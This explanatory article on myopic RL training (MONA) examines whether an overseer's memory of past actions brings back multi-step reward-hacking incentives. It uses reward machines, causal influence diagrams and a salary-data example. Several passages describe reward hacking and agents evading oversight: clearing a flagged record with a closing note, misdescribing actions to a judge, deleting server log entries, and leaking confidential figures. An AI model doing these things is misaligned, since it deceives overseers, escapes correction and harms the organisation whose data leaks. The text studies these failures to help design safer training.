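# How history-dependent approval can bring multi-step incentives back into myopic agent training

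## Single-step training, approval and the overseer's memory

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which work through a task in a series of actions, such as running a search, opening a file or sending an email. The scores rarely capture everything a developer wants, so an agent may learn to score well in ways the developer would reject. Myopic training, one proposed safeguard, reinforces each action only for its own immediate score, so the agent gains nothing by acting to raise later scores. An overseer, which may be a person, a model or a procedure, gives each score and can consider how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

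Overseers usually remember an agent's earlier actions, so they can recognise a harmful sequence even when each action in it looks harmless. But if those memories affect later scores, the agent's current action can change the scores it receives later. Myopic training is meant to give the agent no incentive to use that influence. Whether the overseer's memory restores the incentive depends on details of the training procedure.

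### Reward now and reward later

An RL agent moves through a sequence of states, each of which is the situation at one moment. For an office assistant, a state consists of the request, the open files and the messages so far. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. One run through a task is an episode, and the states and actions in it form a trajectory. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a step as ending wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. A step might be one web request or one full turn of dialogue.

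The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return from step *i* = *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … up to the end of the episode

Ordinary RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Suppose an agent can either finish a small job now for a reward of 1, or spend this step on preparation that earns 0 but makes a reward of 10 available at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the preparation is worth 9 and the small job 1, so ordinary RL reinforces the preparation. Most of RL's power comes from assigning credit for a late success to the early actions that made it possible, without anyone having to identify those actions in advance.

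Single-step training sets γ to 0. This removes every term after the first, so the objective is to choose the action with the highest *r*ᵢ. In the example, training now favours the small job, which has an immediate reward of 1, over the preparatory step, which has an immediate reward of 0. An agent that happened to take the preparatory step would still receive the 10 afterwards, but training would not count that reward towards reinforcing the preparatory step. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count towards reinforcing one action. It is 1 in single-step training, covers the whole remaining episode in ordinary RL, and can take values in between.

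Here, saying that an agent has an "incentive" or "reason" to do something means only that the training procedure makes that behaviour more likely because of the reward it brings. It does not imply that a particular model thinks about its rewards and acts on those thoughts.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want if the designer understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide this into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. Examples are a chatbot that tells users what they already believe because users rate agreement highly, and a coding agent that looks up the expected test outputs and writes them straight into its program. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return, and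 no step is sufficient alone. For example, an agent that writes tests and then code can choose tests so easy that poor code passes them. The easy tests earn little without the poor code that exploits them, and the poor code would fail proper tests.

An overseer may miss the multi-step kind for several reasons. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten options to judge in a single step but 100,000 possible sequences of five steps. Early actions can also spoil the evidence the overseer will use to judge later ones, as the easy tests do. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up to the DeepMind work, describes strategies whose steps are each harmless alone but together produce an unintended outcome, so an overseer who inspects the steps one at a time has no reason to object.

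RL may also find a strategy no human understands. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and saw how good it was only after the game. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins must be a good one, but an office task has no such definition of success. If a baffling strategy gets a high score there, it may be a real discovery or the score may be wrong, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

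The common remedy is to change the reward after somebody notices the bad behaviour, which works only if somebody notices. Farquhar and colleagues point out that scoring every step for good process does not solve the problem if the training algorithm still passes rewards back along the trajectory. The agent then learns a process that looks good at each step and also reaches a high final score by hidden means. Scoring each step separately is therefore not the same as single-step training, because the incentive depends on which scores the algorithm uses when it reinforces an action.

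Single-step training does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking. The argument for using it is that it replaces a hard problem with an easier one. In a companion blog post, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state the two assumptions behind this argument: single actions are easier to evaluate than long trajectories, and single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. Both depend on the size of the step. If one "step" consists of writing a large program and installing it on a company's servers, the overseer again has to judge something long and opaque. The developer has to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and this could severely restrict a very capable agent.

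### Approval as the source of foresight

With nothing but the immediate rewards of a task, a single-step agent would be bad at most useful work. It would never learn to open a file before answering a question about it, since opening files earns nothing. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, supplies the missing foresight through the reward itself. The reward for a step has two parts:

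*r*(MONA) = *r*(immediate) + *r*(approval)

The immediate part of the reward is whatever the task gives at that step. The approval part is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent learns to maximise the sum of the two for the current step only. Suppose answering at once without the file gets an immediate reward of 0.3 and no approval, while opening the file gets an immediate reward of 0 and an approval of 0.8 because the overseer can see that the answer requires it. Training then reinforces opening the file. In practice, a developer may combine both parts into one score.

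The blog post by Farquhar and colleagues names two ways in which later consequences can shape an agent. In "foresight-via-optimization", the algorithm carries later rewards back to earlier actions. In "foresight-via-reward", whoever sets the reward thinks ahead and gives more reward to actions that seem likely to help later. MONA removes the first and relies entirely on the second. The agent can still learn long plans, but it builds them from steps whose value the overseer could see when scoring them. If the overseer can't see the merit of a clever sequence, none of its steps receives extra reward, so training has no tendency to find it.

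The protection that single-step training gives depends on restricting what approval may contain. The overseer may listen to the agent's explanation, consult another model or spend weeks researching the likely effects of an action, but it may not wait to see what the action led to and score it accordingly. Farquhar and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the overseer plays the trajectory to its end, observes the final reward and calculates approval from it as ordinary RL would. The result is then ordinary RL, and single-step training gives no protection. They left open which of the many ways of constructing approval between pure judgement and observed outcome are safe enough. Heath started further experiments from that question.

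In principle, myopic training need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, an agent that maximises one step at a time behaves optimally over the whole task. If approval instead reflects the future reward an expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In practice, performance suffers because the overseer's foresight is limited. A real overseer would have scored Move 37 as a mistake, and an agent trained on that score would not have learned to play it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can no longer check, and did not recommend it for the models of early 2025. They also do not guarantee that it prevents multi-step hacking. It removes a reward for such hacking, but an agent may still stumble into a hack or carry one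 out for reasons of its own.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in 2014 under a different name, approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than searching for the one it calculates would lead to the best outcome. Farquhar and colleagues cite the proposal as having a similar target to their own, which they formalise and turn into a runnable experiment.

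### Why an overseer keeps a record

A company gives an agent access to its files and email for a two-day task. On Monday a manager asks how pay compares between two departments, so the agent opens the confidential salary records. The overseer sees an authorised request and approves. On Tuesday the agent sends a report to a consultant outside the company. This is also routine, so an overseer who looks only at Tuesday's action approves it. If the report draws on the salary records, the company has leaked confidential data even though neither approval was careless.

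The overseer could check the report for salary figures, and often this would be enough. But the report might contain the information only as an average, a ranking or a recommendation that makes sense only to someone who has seen the records. In that case, the overseer's best warning on Tuesday is that the agent opened the records on Monday.

This warning is still needed under single-step training. Such training gives Monday's action no credit for making Tuesday's report more valuable, but an overseer who approves each action separately will still reinforce both, so they can occur together. An overseer who remembers Monday's action can refuse to approve Tuesday's report.

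The approval record is whatever the overseer retains about earlier actions and uses to score later ones. It might be a full transcript, a summary, a running count of suspicious actions or a single yes-or-no flag. Approval is history-dependent if the same action in the same situation can receive different scores because the record differs. For example, sending the report might score 0.9 when the record is clean and 0.1 when it contains the salary files. Computer scientists have formal tools for such rewards, including reward machines, which are small automata that read events and issue rewards based on what has already happened.

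History-dependent approval is the normal case, and MONA's designers seem to have taken it for granted. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked how the method would apply to a general-purpose agent that operates a computer. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". The overseer would then approve going back, and would be unlikely to make the same mistake immediately afterwards, because overseers "do get to see the history of the trajectory". Shah was discussing the agent's usefulness, and his point was that it might be somewhat inefficient but would not get stuck in a loop.

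The paper's formula, which is stronger evidence than a remark in a comment thread, makes approval depend on the current state and action, with no separate term for a record of earlier steps. The remark and the formula are consistent if the state includes the transcript, as it commonly does for a language-model agent. An overseer could hardly judge the twentieth step of a task without knowing something about the previous nineteen. Shah also said he would probably let the overseer see the state immediately after the action, which he thought was mostly safe and a good protection against silly errors. That would be a one-step exception to the ban on using observed consequences.

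### What the record might do to the incentive

The log entry that protects the company on Tuesday also means that opening the salary records on Monday lowers the score Tuesday's report will receive. An agent could keep that score high by leaving the records alone, which would be fine with the company. But it could keep the score just as high by copying the same figures from a spreadsheet the overseer does not log, or by splitting its query into pieces too small to trigger an entry.

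If Monday's action changes how the overseer scores Tuesday's, does training push the agent to choose Monday's action for the sake of Tuesday's score? Let *a*₁ be Monday's action, *m* the record it leaves and *r*₂ Tuesday's reward. The action *a*₁ affects *m*, and *m* affects *r*₂. Those two links come from the overseer's design and hold under any training method. The incentive also requires a link from *r*₂ back to the reinforcement of *a*₁. Without that link, the agent can still shape its record, but training does not favour Monday's actions for shaping it well. Heath briefly describes the opposite case, in which an agent can game approval if it plans over many steps of influence on the approval signal.

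In exact single-step training, only Monday's reward reinforces *a*₁, so the link from later approval is missing. A theorem about control incentives in the MONA paper gives this argument a formal basis. On this view, the overseer's memory alone does not restore the multi-step incentive, but other parts of the training set-up can do so by connecting later approval to earlier behaviour. The most direct connection is an algorithm that passes credit back across steps, either by using a longer horizon or by scoring a whole trajectory and reinforcing every action in it. An overseer who rates Monday's action by its likely later effects may also count "this will keep Tuesday's approval high" as a benefit, which brings a forecast of Tuesday's score into Monday's reward. Developers can create a connection without changing the training rule if they run several versions of an agent and keep the one with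 the most total approval, since this favours any version that happens to manage its record well. Finally, some effects last beyond the episode, because developers may retrain the overseer on what the agent did, and a capable agent may reason about how its present conduct will shape its later training.

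## How an overseer's record of past actions works

In the salary example, the same report to the same consultant scores 0.9 on one Tuesday and 0.1 on another, and nothing that happens on either day explains the difference. Standard RL theory doesn't allow for this because it assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier events, so in its most general form it is a function that takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a number.

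Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot's state covers only the present moment, deliveries that earn a reward look identical to deliveries that do not. A learning algorithm that treats the reward as Markovian may settle on always making coffee or never making it, depending on how often people ask and how much coffee costs to make. Many ordinary procedures also depend on what happened earlier. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, mention legal filings and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, which both require steps in a particular order.

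### A two-state reward machine

A reward machine is a compact way to write such a reward down. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, build it from a finite-state automaton, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. These states are separate from the environment's states: they summarise what has happened so far, while the environment's state describes how things are now. The full specification has these parts:

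- a finite set of machine states, *U*, one of which is the initial state *u*₀;
- a labelling function, *L*, which takes the situation before a step, the action and the situation after it, and returns whichever events from a short fixed vocabulary occurred;
- a transition rule, δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and those events and gives the next machine state;
- a reward rule, δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

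Some machines also have terminal states, which end the task.

The rule against sending reports after opening the salary records needs a vocabulary of two events. "Records" means the agent opened the confidential files, and "external" means it sent something outside the company. The machine starts in the state *clean* and moves permanently to the state *flagged* when "records" occurs. Sending something outside scores 0.9 in *clean* and 0.1 in *flagged*, and any other routine action scores 0.8 in both.

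| Action | Events | Machine state before | Score | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: open the salary records for the manager | records | clean | 0.8 | flagged |
| Monday: answer the manager's question | none | flagged | 0.8 | flagged |
| Tuesday: send the report to the consultant | external | flagged | 0.1 | flagged |

If the agent had sent the report before opening the records, sending it would have scored 0.9 and opening the records would still have scored 0.8. The agent could also run a script that opens the records and sends the report in a single step. The labelling function then returns both events while the machine is still in *clean*, so the leak scores 0.9 unless the designer gives that combination its own low score.

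### The record becomes part of the state

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, use the term "reward conflict" for two occasions on which the situation, the action and the result are all the same but the rewards differ. A conflict of this kind suggests that the reward depends on something missing from the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues supply the missing part by pairing each environment state *s* with a machine state *u*. In the resulting process, known as the product of the two, action *a* leads from (*s*, *u*) to (*s*′, *u*′) with these probabilities:

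*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) if *u*′ = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment moves exactly as before, and the machine state updates based on what happened. The reward for the step is δᵣ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)), which depends only on the current pair and the step the agent takes from it. The reward is therefore Markovian again, and every policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original problem. A remembered transcript fits into MONA's formula in the same way.

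Researchers use the product because it lets them apply standard RL algorithms to rewards that depend on the past. Without the product, the overseer's memory sits inside the reward function, which looks like a fixed rule outside the agent's reach. In the product, that memory is part of the state, along with the open files and the inbox, and the agent's actions can change it too. An algorithm that can learn to unlock a door before walking through it can also learn to keep the machine in *clean* before sending a report. Gaon and Brafman observe that actions have random effects on ordinary state variables but deterministic effects on the added memory variables. The record may therefore be easier to control than the rest of the agent's surroundings, although the product alone does not determine whether training favours controlling it.

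The overseer's record remains part of the state even when the agent cannot see it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove that withholding the event labels does not change the optimal behaviour if the agent fully observes its environment. It can change the optimal behaviour if the agent observes only part of its environment, as most office agents do, although their transcripts usually show which files they opened.

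### What a finite record can express

A Markovian reward needs a machine with only one state, because the reward doesn't depend on earlier steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that a machine with more states can express any rule that sorts histories into a finite number of classes, if regular expressions can describe those classes. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. Such a machine can express "after opening the records, send nothing outside until the legal department signs off", because the sign-off can return it to *clean*. It can also express "flag the fifth small salary query", using one state for each count from zero to five. The number of states can grow quickly, however. A machine that keeps a separate yes-or-no flag for each of ten kinds of sensitive file needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states.

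A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it cannot count without limit. If a rule depends on an exact count of past events, and that count can keep growing, two different counts will eventually share a state and the machine will treat them alike from then on. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a store that releases the most recently added item first. If an agent grants itself a series of temporary permissions, a machine with a stack could check that the agent gives them up in reverse order, however many there are.

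This limit matters less in practice because real episodes have a maximum length. If an agent takes at most 1,000 steps and makes at most one query per step, 1,001 states are enough to count its queries. The designer's choice of threshold is a more practical weakness, since a machine that flags the fifth query won't catch an agent that gets what it needs in four.

### When the labelling function is wrong

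A reward machine responds to labels, and the labels may not match what happened. The labelling function can miss an event or report one that never occurred. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how quickly a good detector becomes unreliable when the event is rare. In their example, an agent moves around a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent. When the sensor fires, the probability that coffee is really there is

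(0.99 × 2/108) ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

so about one detection in three is false. If only one office action in 1,000 opens the salary records, the same calculation gives about 9%, and roughly ten of every eleven entries in the record would be false alarms. If the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 steps and never touches the records still has a 63% chance of ending up flagged.

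Li and colleagues studied how agents estimate the machine's state from unreliable labels. The simplest method takes the most likely label at each step as true, so one mistake carries over into every later estimate. A second method keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every step, but it fails when errors repeat. In one of their test problems, a mining robot assigns a 30% chance to a certain square containing gold. After it digs there once, the estimated probability that it has obtained gold is 0.3. After a second dig the estimate rises to 0.51, and after *k* digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true probability stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the square contains gold. Robots trained with this method dug the same square repeatedly.

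In a driving task from the same experiments, agents that kept a single best guess often reversed through a red light, which kept its colour out of view of their forward-facing camera. A third method, which trained a model to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, performed well in every task.

In these experiments, rewards depended on what actually happened, and the faulty estimates affected only the agent's decisions. But an overseer's record determines the score itself. If the overseer updated its record by the second method, digging the same square again really would raise the robot's later approval.

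Developers can also train the labelling function. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, could label images of the traffic light task almost as well as a model trained specifically for it. Another risk is that a labelling function trained from rewards alone may learn wrong labels that fit all the observed rewards. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) discusses these "reasoning shortcuts". In one of its tasks, an agent has to visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava square in any order. A labelling function that swaps the labels for the pickaxe and the door still predicts every reward correctly. Similarly, if employees in the training data always opened salary records through the payroll program, a labelling function might learn to detect the program and miss an agent that copied the figures from a spreadsheet.

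### Automata, language-model judges and process reward models

An explicit automaton is the easiest form of record to inspect, because anyone can list its states and work out which action moves it from one to another. But it covers only the events that somebody thought to name. For example, a pay ranking in a spreadsheet that nobody listed leaves the automaton in the *clean* state.

A language-model judge reads the trajectory so far and scores the latest step. Nobody has to name the relevant events in advance, and the judge may detect, for example, that a ranking in Tuesday's report could only have come from Monday's files. Here the approval record is the transcript. The judge has no short list of states to examine, and the parts of the transcript that influence its score may change from one case to the next. If it scores the same action 0.7 on one occasion and 0.8 on another, the difference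 could come from something earlier in the transcript or from noise. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, found the same difficulty in methods that reconstruct a reward machine from the rewards it gives. When the rewards are noisy, these methods either find no machine that fits or produce an enormous one that treats noise as dependence on past events. Their method avoids this, but it requires a limit, known in advance, on how far noise can move a reward.

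Judges also miss errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for five small open models that had to find the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. On a set of school-level problems, one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, accepted every correct solution but located the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones. Today's leading models are much stronger, but a judge with this pattern of errors would seem reliable to a developer who mostly checked it on good trajectories.

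A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common type. A marker follows each step, and at each marker the model computes a score from the prefix, which is the problem and all the steps so far. The score for step five therefore depends on steps one to four, although nobody designed a separate memory. The model is trained to predict the probability that a solution beginning with this prefix will reach the correct answer. To estimate that probability, developers typically have a language model finish the solution several times and count the successes.

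These counts are noisy. A prefix with a true success rate of one half will often produce anywhere from six to ten successes in 16 attempts. This 2026 paper therefore introduces BetaPRM, a model that outputs both an estimate of the success rate and a measure of that estimate's reliability. Using both outputs to select among 16 candidate solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. An overseer could use the reliability measure to give less weight to scores based on an uncertain assessment of past actions.

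### Permanent flags

A PRM trained on success rates scores a prefix by how well the rest of the solution is likely to go. Jia and colleagues object that this makes the actual error hard to locate, and they label prefixes by correctness instead. A prefix gets the label 0 if it contains no logical error and 1 if it contains at least one. Adding steps cannot remove an error that is already there, so

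*y*(first *t* + 1 steps) ≥ *y*(first *t* steps)

and a prefix that is wrong once stays wrong. This makes the label a permanent flag, an entry in the approval record that no later action can remove. The *flagged* state in the salary example is another. Parac and colleagues' machines include a rejecting state, which stands for unrecoverable failure.

A case study by Jia and colleagues shows a permanent flag in operation. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of a set of different positive integers whose product is 84. The model's estimated probability of an error is 0.18 after the first step and 0.03 after the second. In the third step, the solution uses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which repeats 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.84. The fourth step contains no new mistake and correctly adds the four numbers to get 14, but the estimate rises again, to 0.94. The answer happens to be right, because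 3, 4 and 7 also multiply to 84 and add up to 14.

If an overseer turned these labels directly into approval, an agent would learn little from anything it did after its first error. Every later action would score close to zero, whether it repaired the damage or made it worse. Training reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline. If the baseline comes from other actions taken after the same error, all the advantages are near zero and training gets almost no signal. If it comes from a mixture of flagged and unflagged trajectories, every action after the error has a negative advantage, so training discourages all of them, including good repairs. The salary machine largely avoids this problem because its flag lowers the score of only one kind of action, and the agent can still score 0.8 for its other work on Tuesday.

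The warning also has to come in time. Jia and colleagues train their model without labels for individual steps, using only whether the final answer was right. An early version used the highest error estimate from any prefix as the estimate for the whole solution. The model learned to give estimates near zero at almost every step and a high one only at the end, because the last prefix contains all the others and is enough to predict whether the answer is right. A record like this would give no warning until the consultant already had the report. Their final method spreads credit over all the prefixes and gives more weight to those with higher error estimates.

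Some errors should not count against an agent permanently. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code. An agent often guesses the name of a column, gets an error message and then looks up the right name. General-purpose process reward models (PRMs) penalised such steps heavily even when the agent later reached the correct answer. The paper's own model, DataPRM, uses three grades to separate mistakes the agent can correct from those it cannot.

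Jia and colleagues sketch a version of their method for reasoning that includes corrections. It scores only the claims the solution still relies on, so withdrawing a false claim would clear the flag. This works for an argument, because a withdrawn claim no longer supports anything, but an agent that has read the salary records cannot undo having read them. Allowing withdrawals also gives the agent an action that improves its record, and the scorer has to judge whether each correction is genuine.

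### Environment logs and the agent's own account

A file server can log every opened document without the agent's help, and the agent can change that log only by acting differently in the environment. A record built from the agent's plans, explanations and summaries is easier to influence, because the agent writes it. The agent can open the salary records and describe the step as "gathering background material", and a judge that reads only the description has no reason to flag it. The transcript of a language-model agent usually mixes both kinds of evidence, since it includes the agent's messages and the output of its tools.

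An accurate log can still lack the information an overseer needs. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that had to map deforestation risk around proposed roads. The agent wrote that it would draw a risk zone 5.5 kilometres wide and save the map. Its code ran and the output read "Successfully saved", but the saved map didn't include the zone. They call this a silent error because the code runs without an error message but the result is wrong. A general-purpose PRM marked the step as correct. In their tests on data analysis, using any of three such PRMs to choose among an agent's answers worked no better than taking the most common answer.

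DataPRM can run its own checks in the environment before it scores a step, so it does not have to rely on the transcript. With 4 billion parameters, it selected better answers than a model with 235 billion parameters that scored its own work. These checks help when an action leaves a trace that the overseer can find later. Reading a file often leaves no trace except an entry in the server's log. An agent with permission to edit that log can delete the entry with a single command.

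## What single-step training does with a remembered state

Under exact single-step training, whether an agent learns to delete a log entry depends only on the reward for the deletion itself. If deleting the entry earns less than carrying on with the job, training discourages it, no matter how much more the agent would earn later with a clean log.

### A record the agent can clear

A small change to the salary example shows this in numbers. In the earlier version, no later action could remove the flag. Now suppose the overseer removes it when the agent writes a closing note, a short message reporting that it has finished with the salary records. The record is Flagged if the agent has opened the salary files since its last closing note, and Clear otherwise. The salary figures stay in the agent's transcript after it writes the note, so it can still put them in a report.

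| Record before the step | Action | Reward | Record after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | ordinary work | 1 | Flagged |
| Flagged | send a report outside the company | −10 | Flagged |
| Flagged | write a closing note | 0 | Clear |
| Clear | ordinary work | 1 | Clear |
| Clear | send a report outside the company | 3 | Clear |

The overseer's mistake is the reset, since a reward of 3 is reasonable for a report by an agent that has never seen the salary files, and −10 reflects the harm of a leak.

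Suppose the agent has just opened the files at the manager's request. An overseer with no memory cannot tell the next report from any other, so it gives an approval score of 3 for sending it and 1 for ordinary work. Single-step training then reinforces sending, and the agent leaks the figures at the first opportunity. Myopia doesn't prevent this, because sending gets the higher score immediately.

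An overseer with the record gives 1 for work, −10 for sending the figures and 0 for the note. Training reinforces work, which leaves the record Flagged, so the agent faces the same three rewards at the next step and works again. Over 20 steps it earns 20, and the figures stay inside the company. The agent keeps working even though a note followed by a report would earn 3 over two steps, compared with 2 for work.

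An agent in training also tries actions more or less at random, so it will sometimes write a note and then send a report. Single-step training treats the two actions separately. The note earned 0 where work would have earned 1, so the agent becomes less likely to write it. The report earned 3, so the agent becomes more likely to send reports when the record is Clear. Sending reports then is right for an agent that never opened the salary files, but it is also the second half of the leak, which the agent has now fully learned. Only the low reward for the note keeps the agent from reaching a state where it would send the figures.

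### The test for a control incentive

The result in this example could depend on the particular numbers. Farquhar and colleagues reach a more general result with causal influence diagrams, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses to work out what a training objective encourages. Such a diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, utility nodes stand for the quantities the agent maximises, and structure nodes stand for everything else. No arrows leave utility nodes. An arrow means that the node it leaves directly affects the node it enters, and an arrow into the decision node means that the agent can observe that variable before it chooses.

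An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it can influence the variable and thereby change its utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. The lecturer has no control incentive on student illness, which also affects attendance, because the decision can't change who falls ill.

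The formal definition relies on an imaginary swap. Let *X* be a variable and *d* an action the agent could have taken instead of its best one. Give *X* the value it would have had under *d*, but let the agent's actual action determine everything else that does not depend on *X*. Everitt and colleagues write the resulting utility as *U* with the subscript *X*(*d*). A control incentive on *X* exists if, for every optimal policy, some such swap changes the expected utility:

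E[*U*<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub> | what the agent observes] ≠ E[*U* | what the agent observes]

In the salary example, ordinary work is the best single-step action when the record is Flagged. Let *X* be the record after this step and *d* be the closing note. The swap describes an agent that worked as usual but whose record came out Clear. Its reward for this step is still 1, so it has no control incentive on the next record. If its utility also included the next step's reward, the swap would affect its utility, because the best available reward at that step would rise from 1 to 3.

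Everitt and colleagues prove that inspecting the diagram can replace this calculation. A diagram allows a control incentive on *X* if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. There is no incentive without such a path, whatever the numbers, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether it exists depends on the numbers, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. The conclusion also depends on a correct diagram, since an arrow the designer overlooked could complete a path.

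Farquhar and colleagues draw one diagram for ordinary RL and one for MONA. In both, the action *a*ᵢ affects the state *s*ᵢ, which affects the reward for step *i* and also the next state, and so on to the final step *T*. The state *s*ᵢ here is the situation that the action produces and the overseer scores. Ordinary RL makes every reward from step *i* onwards a utility node. MONA includes only the two parts of the current reward, the immediate part and the approval part. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the consequences for an agent choosing *a*ᵢ:

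- a MONA agent has a control incentive on *s*ᵢ and on both parts of the reward for step *i*, but on no later state or reward;
- an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step *i* to step *T*.

The proof applies the test to one chain of arrows:

*a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ₊₁ → … → *s*ⱼ → *r*ⱼ

Under ordinary RL, the reward *r*ⱼ at every later step *j* is a utility node, so the agent has a control incentive on everything along the chain. Under MONA, actions still have consequences, so the same chain exists, but *r*ⱼ is not a utility node and no arrow runs from it back to the current reward.

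The overseer's record adds one more node per step. Let *m*ᵢ be the record before step *i* and *m*ᵢ₊₁ the record after it. The overseer uses *m*ᵢ to score step *i* and *m*ᵢ₊₁ to score the next one, which gives the path

*a*ᵢ → *m*ᵢ₊₁ → *r*ᵢ₊₁

Single-step training does not count *r*ᵢ₊₁ when it reinforces *a*ᵢ, so the path from *a*ᵢ through the record leads to a reward outside the agent's utility. The theorem already covers this case because the product construction includes the record in the state. This holds whether the record is a single flag, a running count or a full transcript, even if the agent can control it perfectly.

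Single-step training teaches the agent to respond to the record it has. In the example, the agent works when the record is Flagged and sends reports when it is Clear. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, which exists for a variable when every optimal policy would act differently in some situation if that variable changed. *IID vs Myopia*, a LessWrong post, similarly distinguishes not remembering the past from not looking ahead to the future. Its example is sequential prediction where the goal is to predict each next item accurately, not to maximize overall accuracy. In the same way, an agent can make full use of its history while training gives it no incentive to influence its future.

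Developers can also remove a control incentive at a different point on the path. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has a control incentive on those opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changes in the user's opinions don't affect the reward. The equivalent change for an overseer would be to score every action as if the record were still in its original state, but the overseer would then lose the warning the record was meant to provide. Single-step training keeps the record's effect on later scores and removes those scores from the objective for earlier actions.

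### When the record changes before the score

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has a control incentive on *s*ᵢ, and therefore on anything the action changes before the overseer scores that action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. If the overseer updates the record before scoring the same step, the agent also has an incentive to manipulate the record.

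Suppose the record is Flagged, and the agent writes a closing note and sends the report in a single step. An overseer that scores the step before updating the record gives −10. If the overseer updates first, it changes the record to Clear and then gives 3. In the second case, the path runs from *a*ᵢ through the updated record to *r*ᵢ, which is a utility node. Single-step training will reinforce the combined action because 3 is more than the 1 for ordinary work, and this makes it a case of single-step reward hacking.

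If the overseer scores a step before updating the record, it misses the earlier script that opens the salary files and sends them out in one step, because the record is still Clear at that point. The overseer can catch both combinations by giving the lower score if the record was Flagged before or during the step.

A language-model judge that reads the transcript usually updates its remembered state before it scores a step, because the transcript already contains the message the agent wrote during that step. A misleading description of an action can therefore raise the score for that same action. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Larger steps make the problem worse because the agent can change more of the record before the overseer gives a score.

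### Clearing the record by accident

Single-step training can produce a multi-step behaviour even without a multi-step incentive. Suppose the overseer likes tidy paperwork and gives 1.5 for a closing note instead of 0. When the record is Flagged, the note now earns more than ordinary work, so training reinforces it. The note changes the record to Clear, and sending the report at the next step earns 3. The agent leaks the salary figures in two steps, and training has reinforced each one for its own immediate reward.

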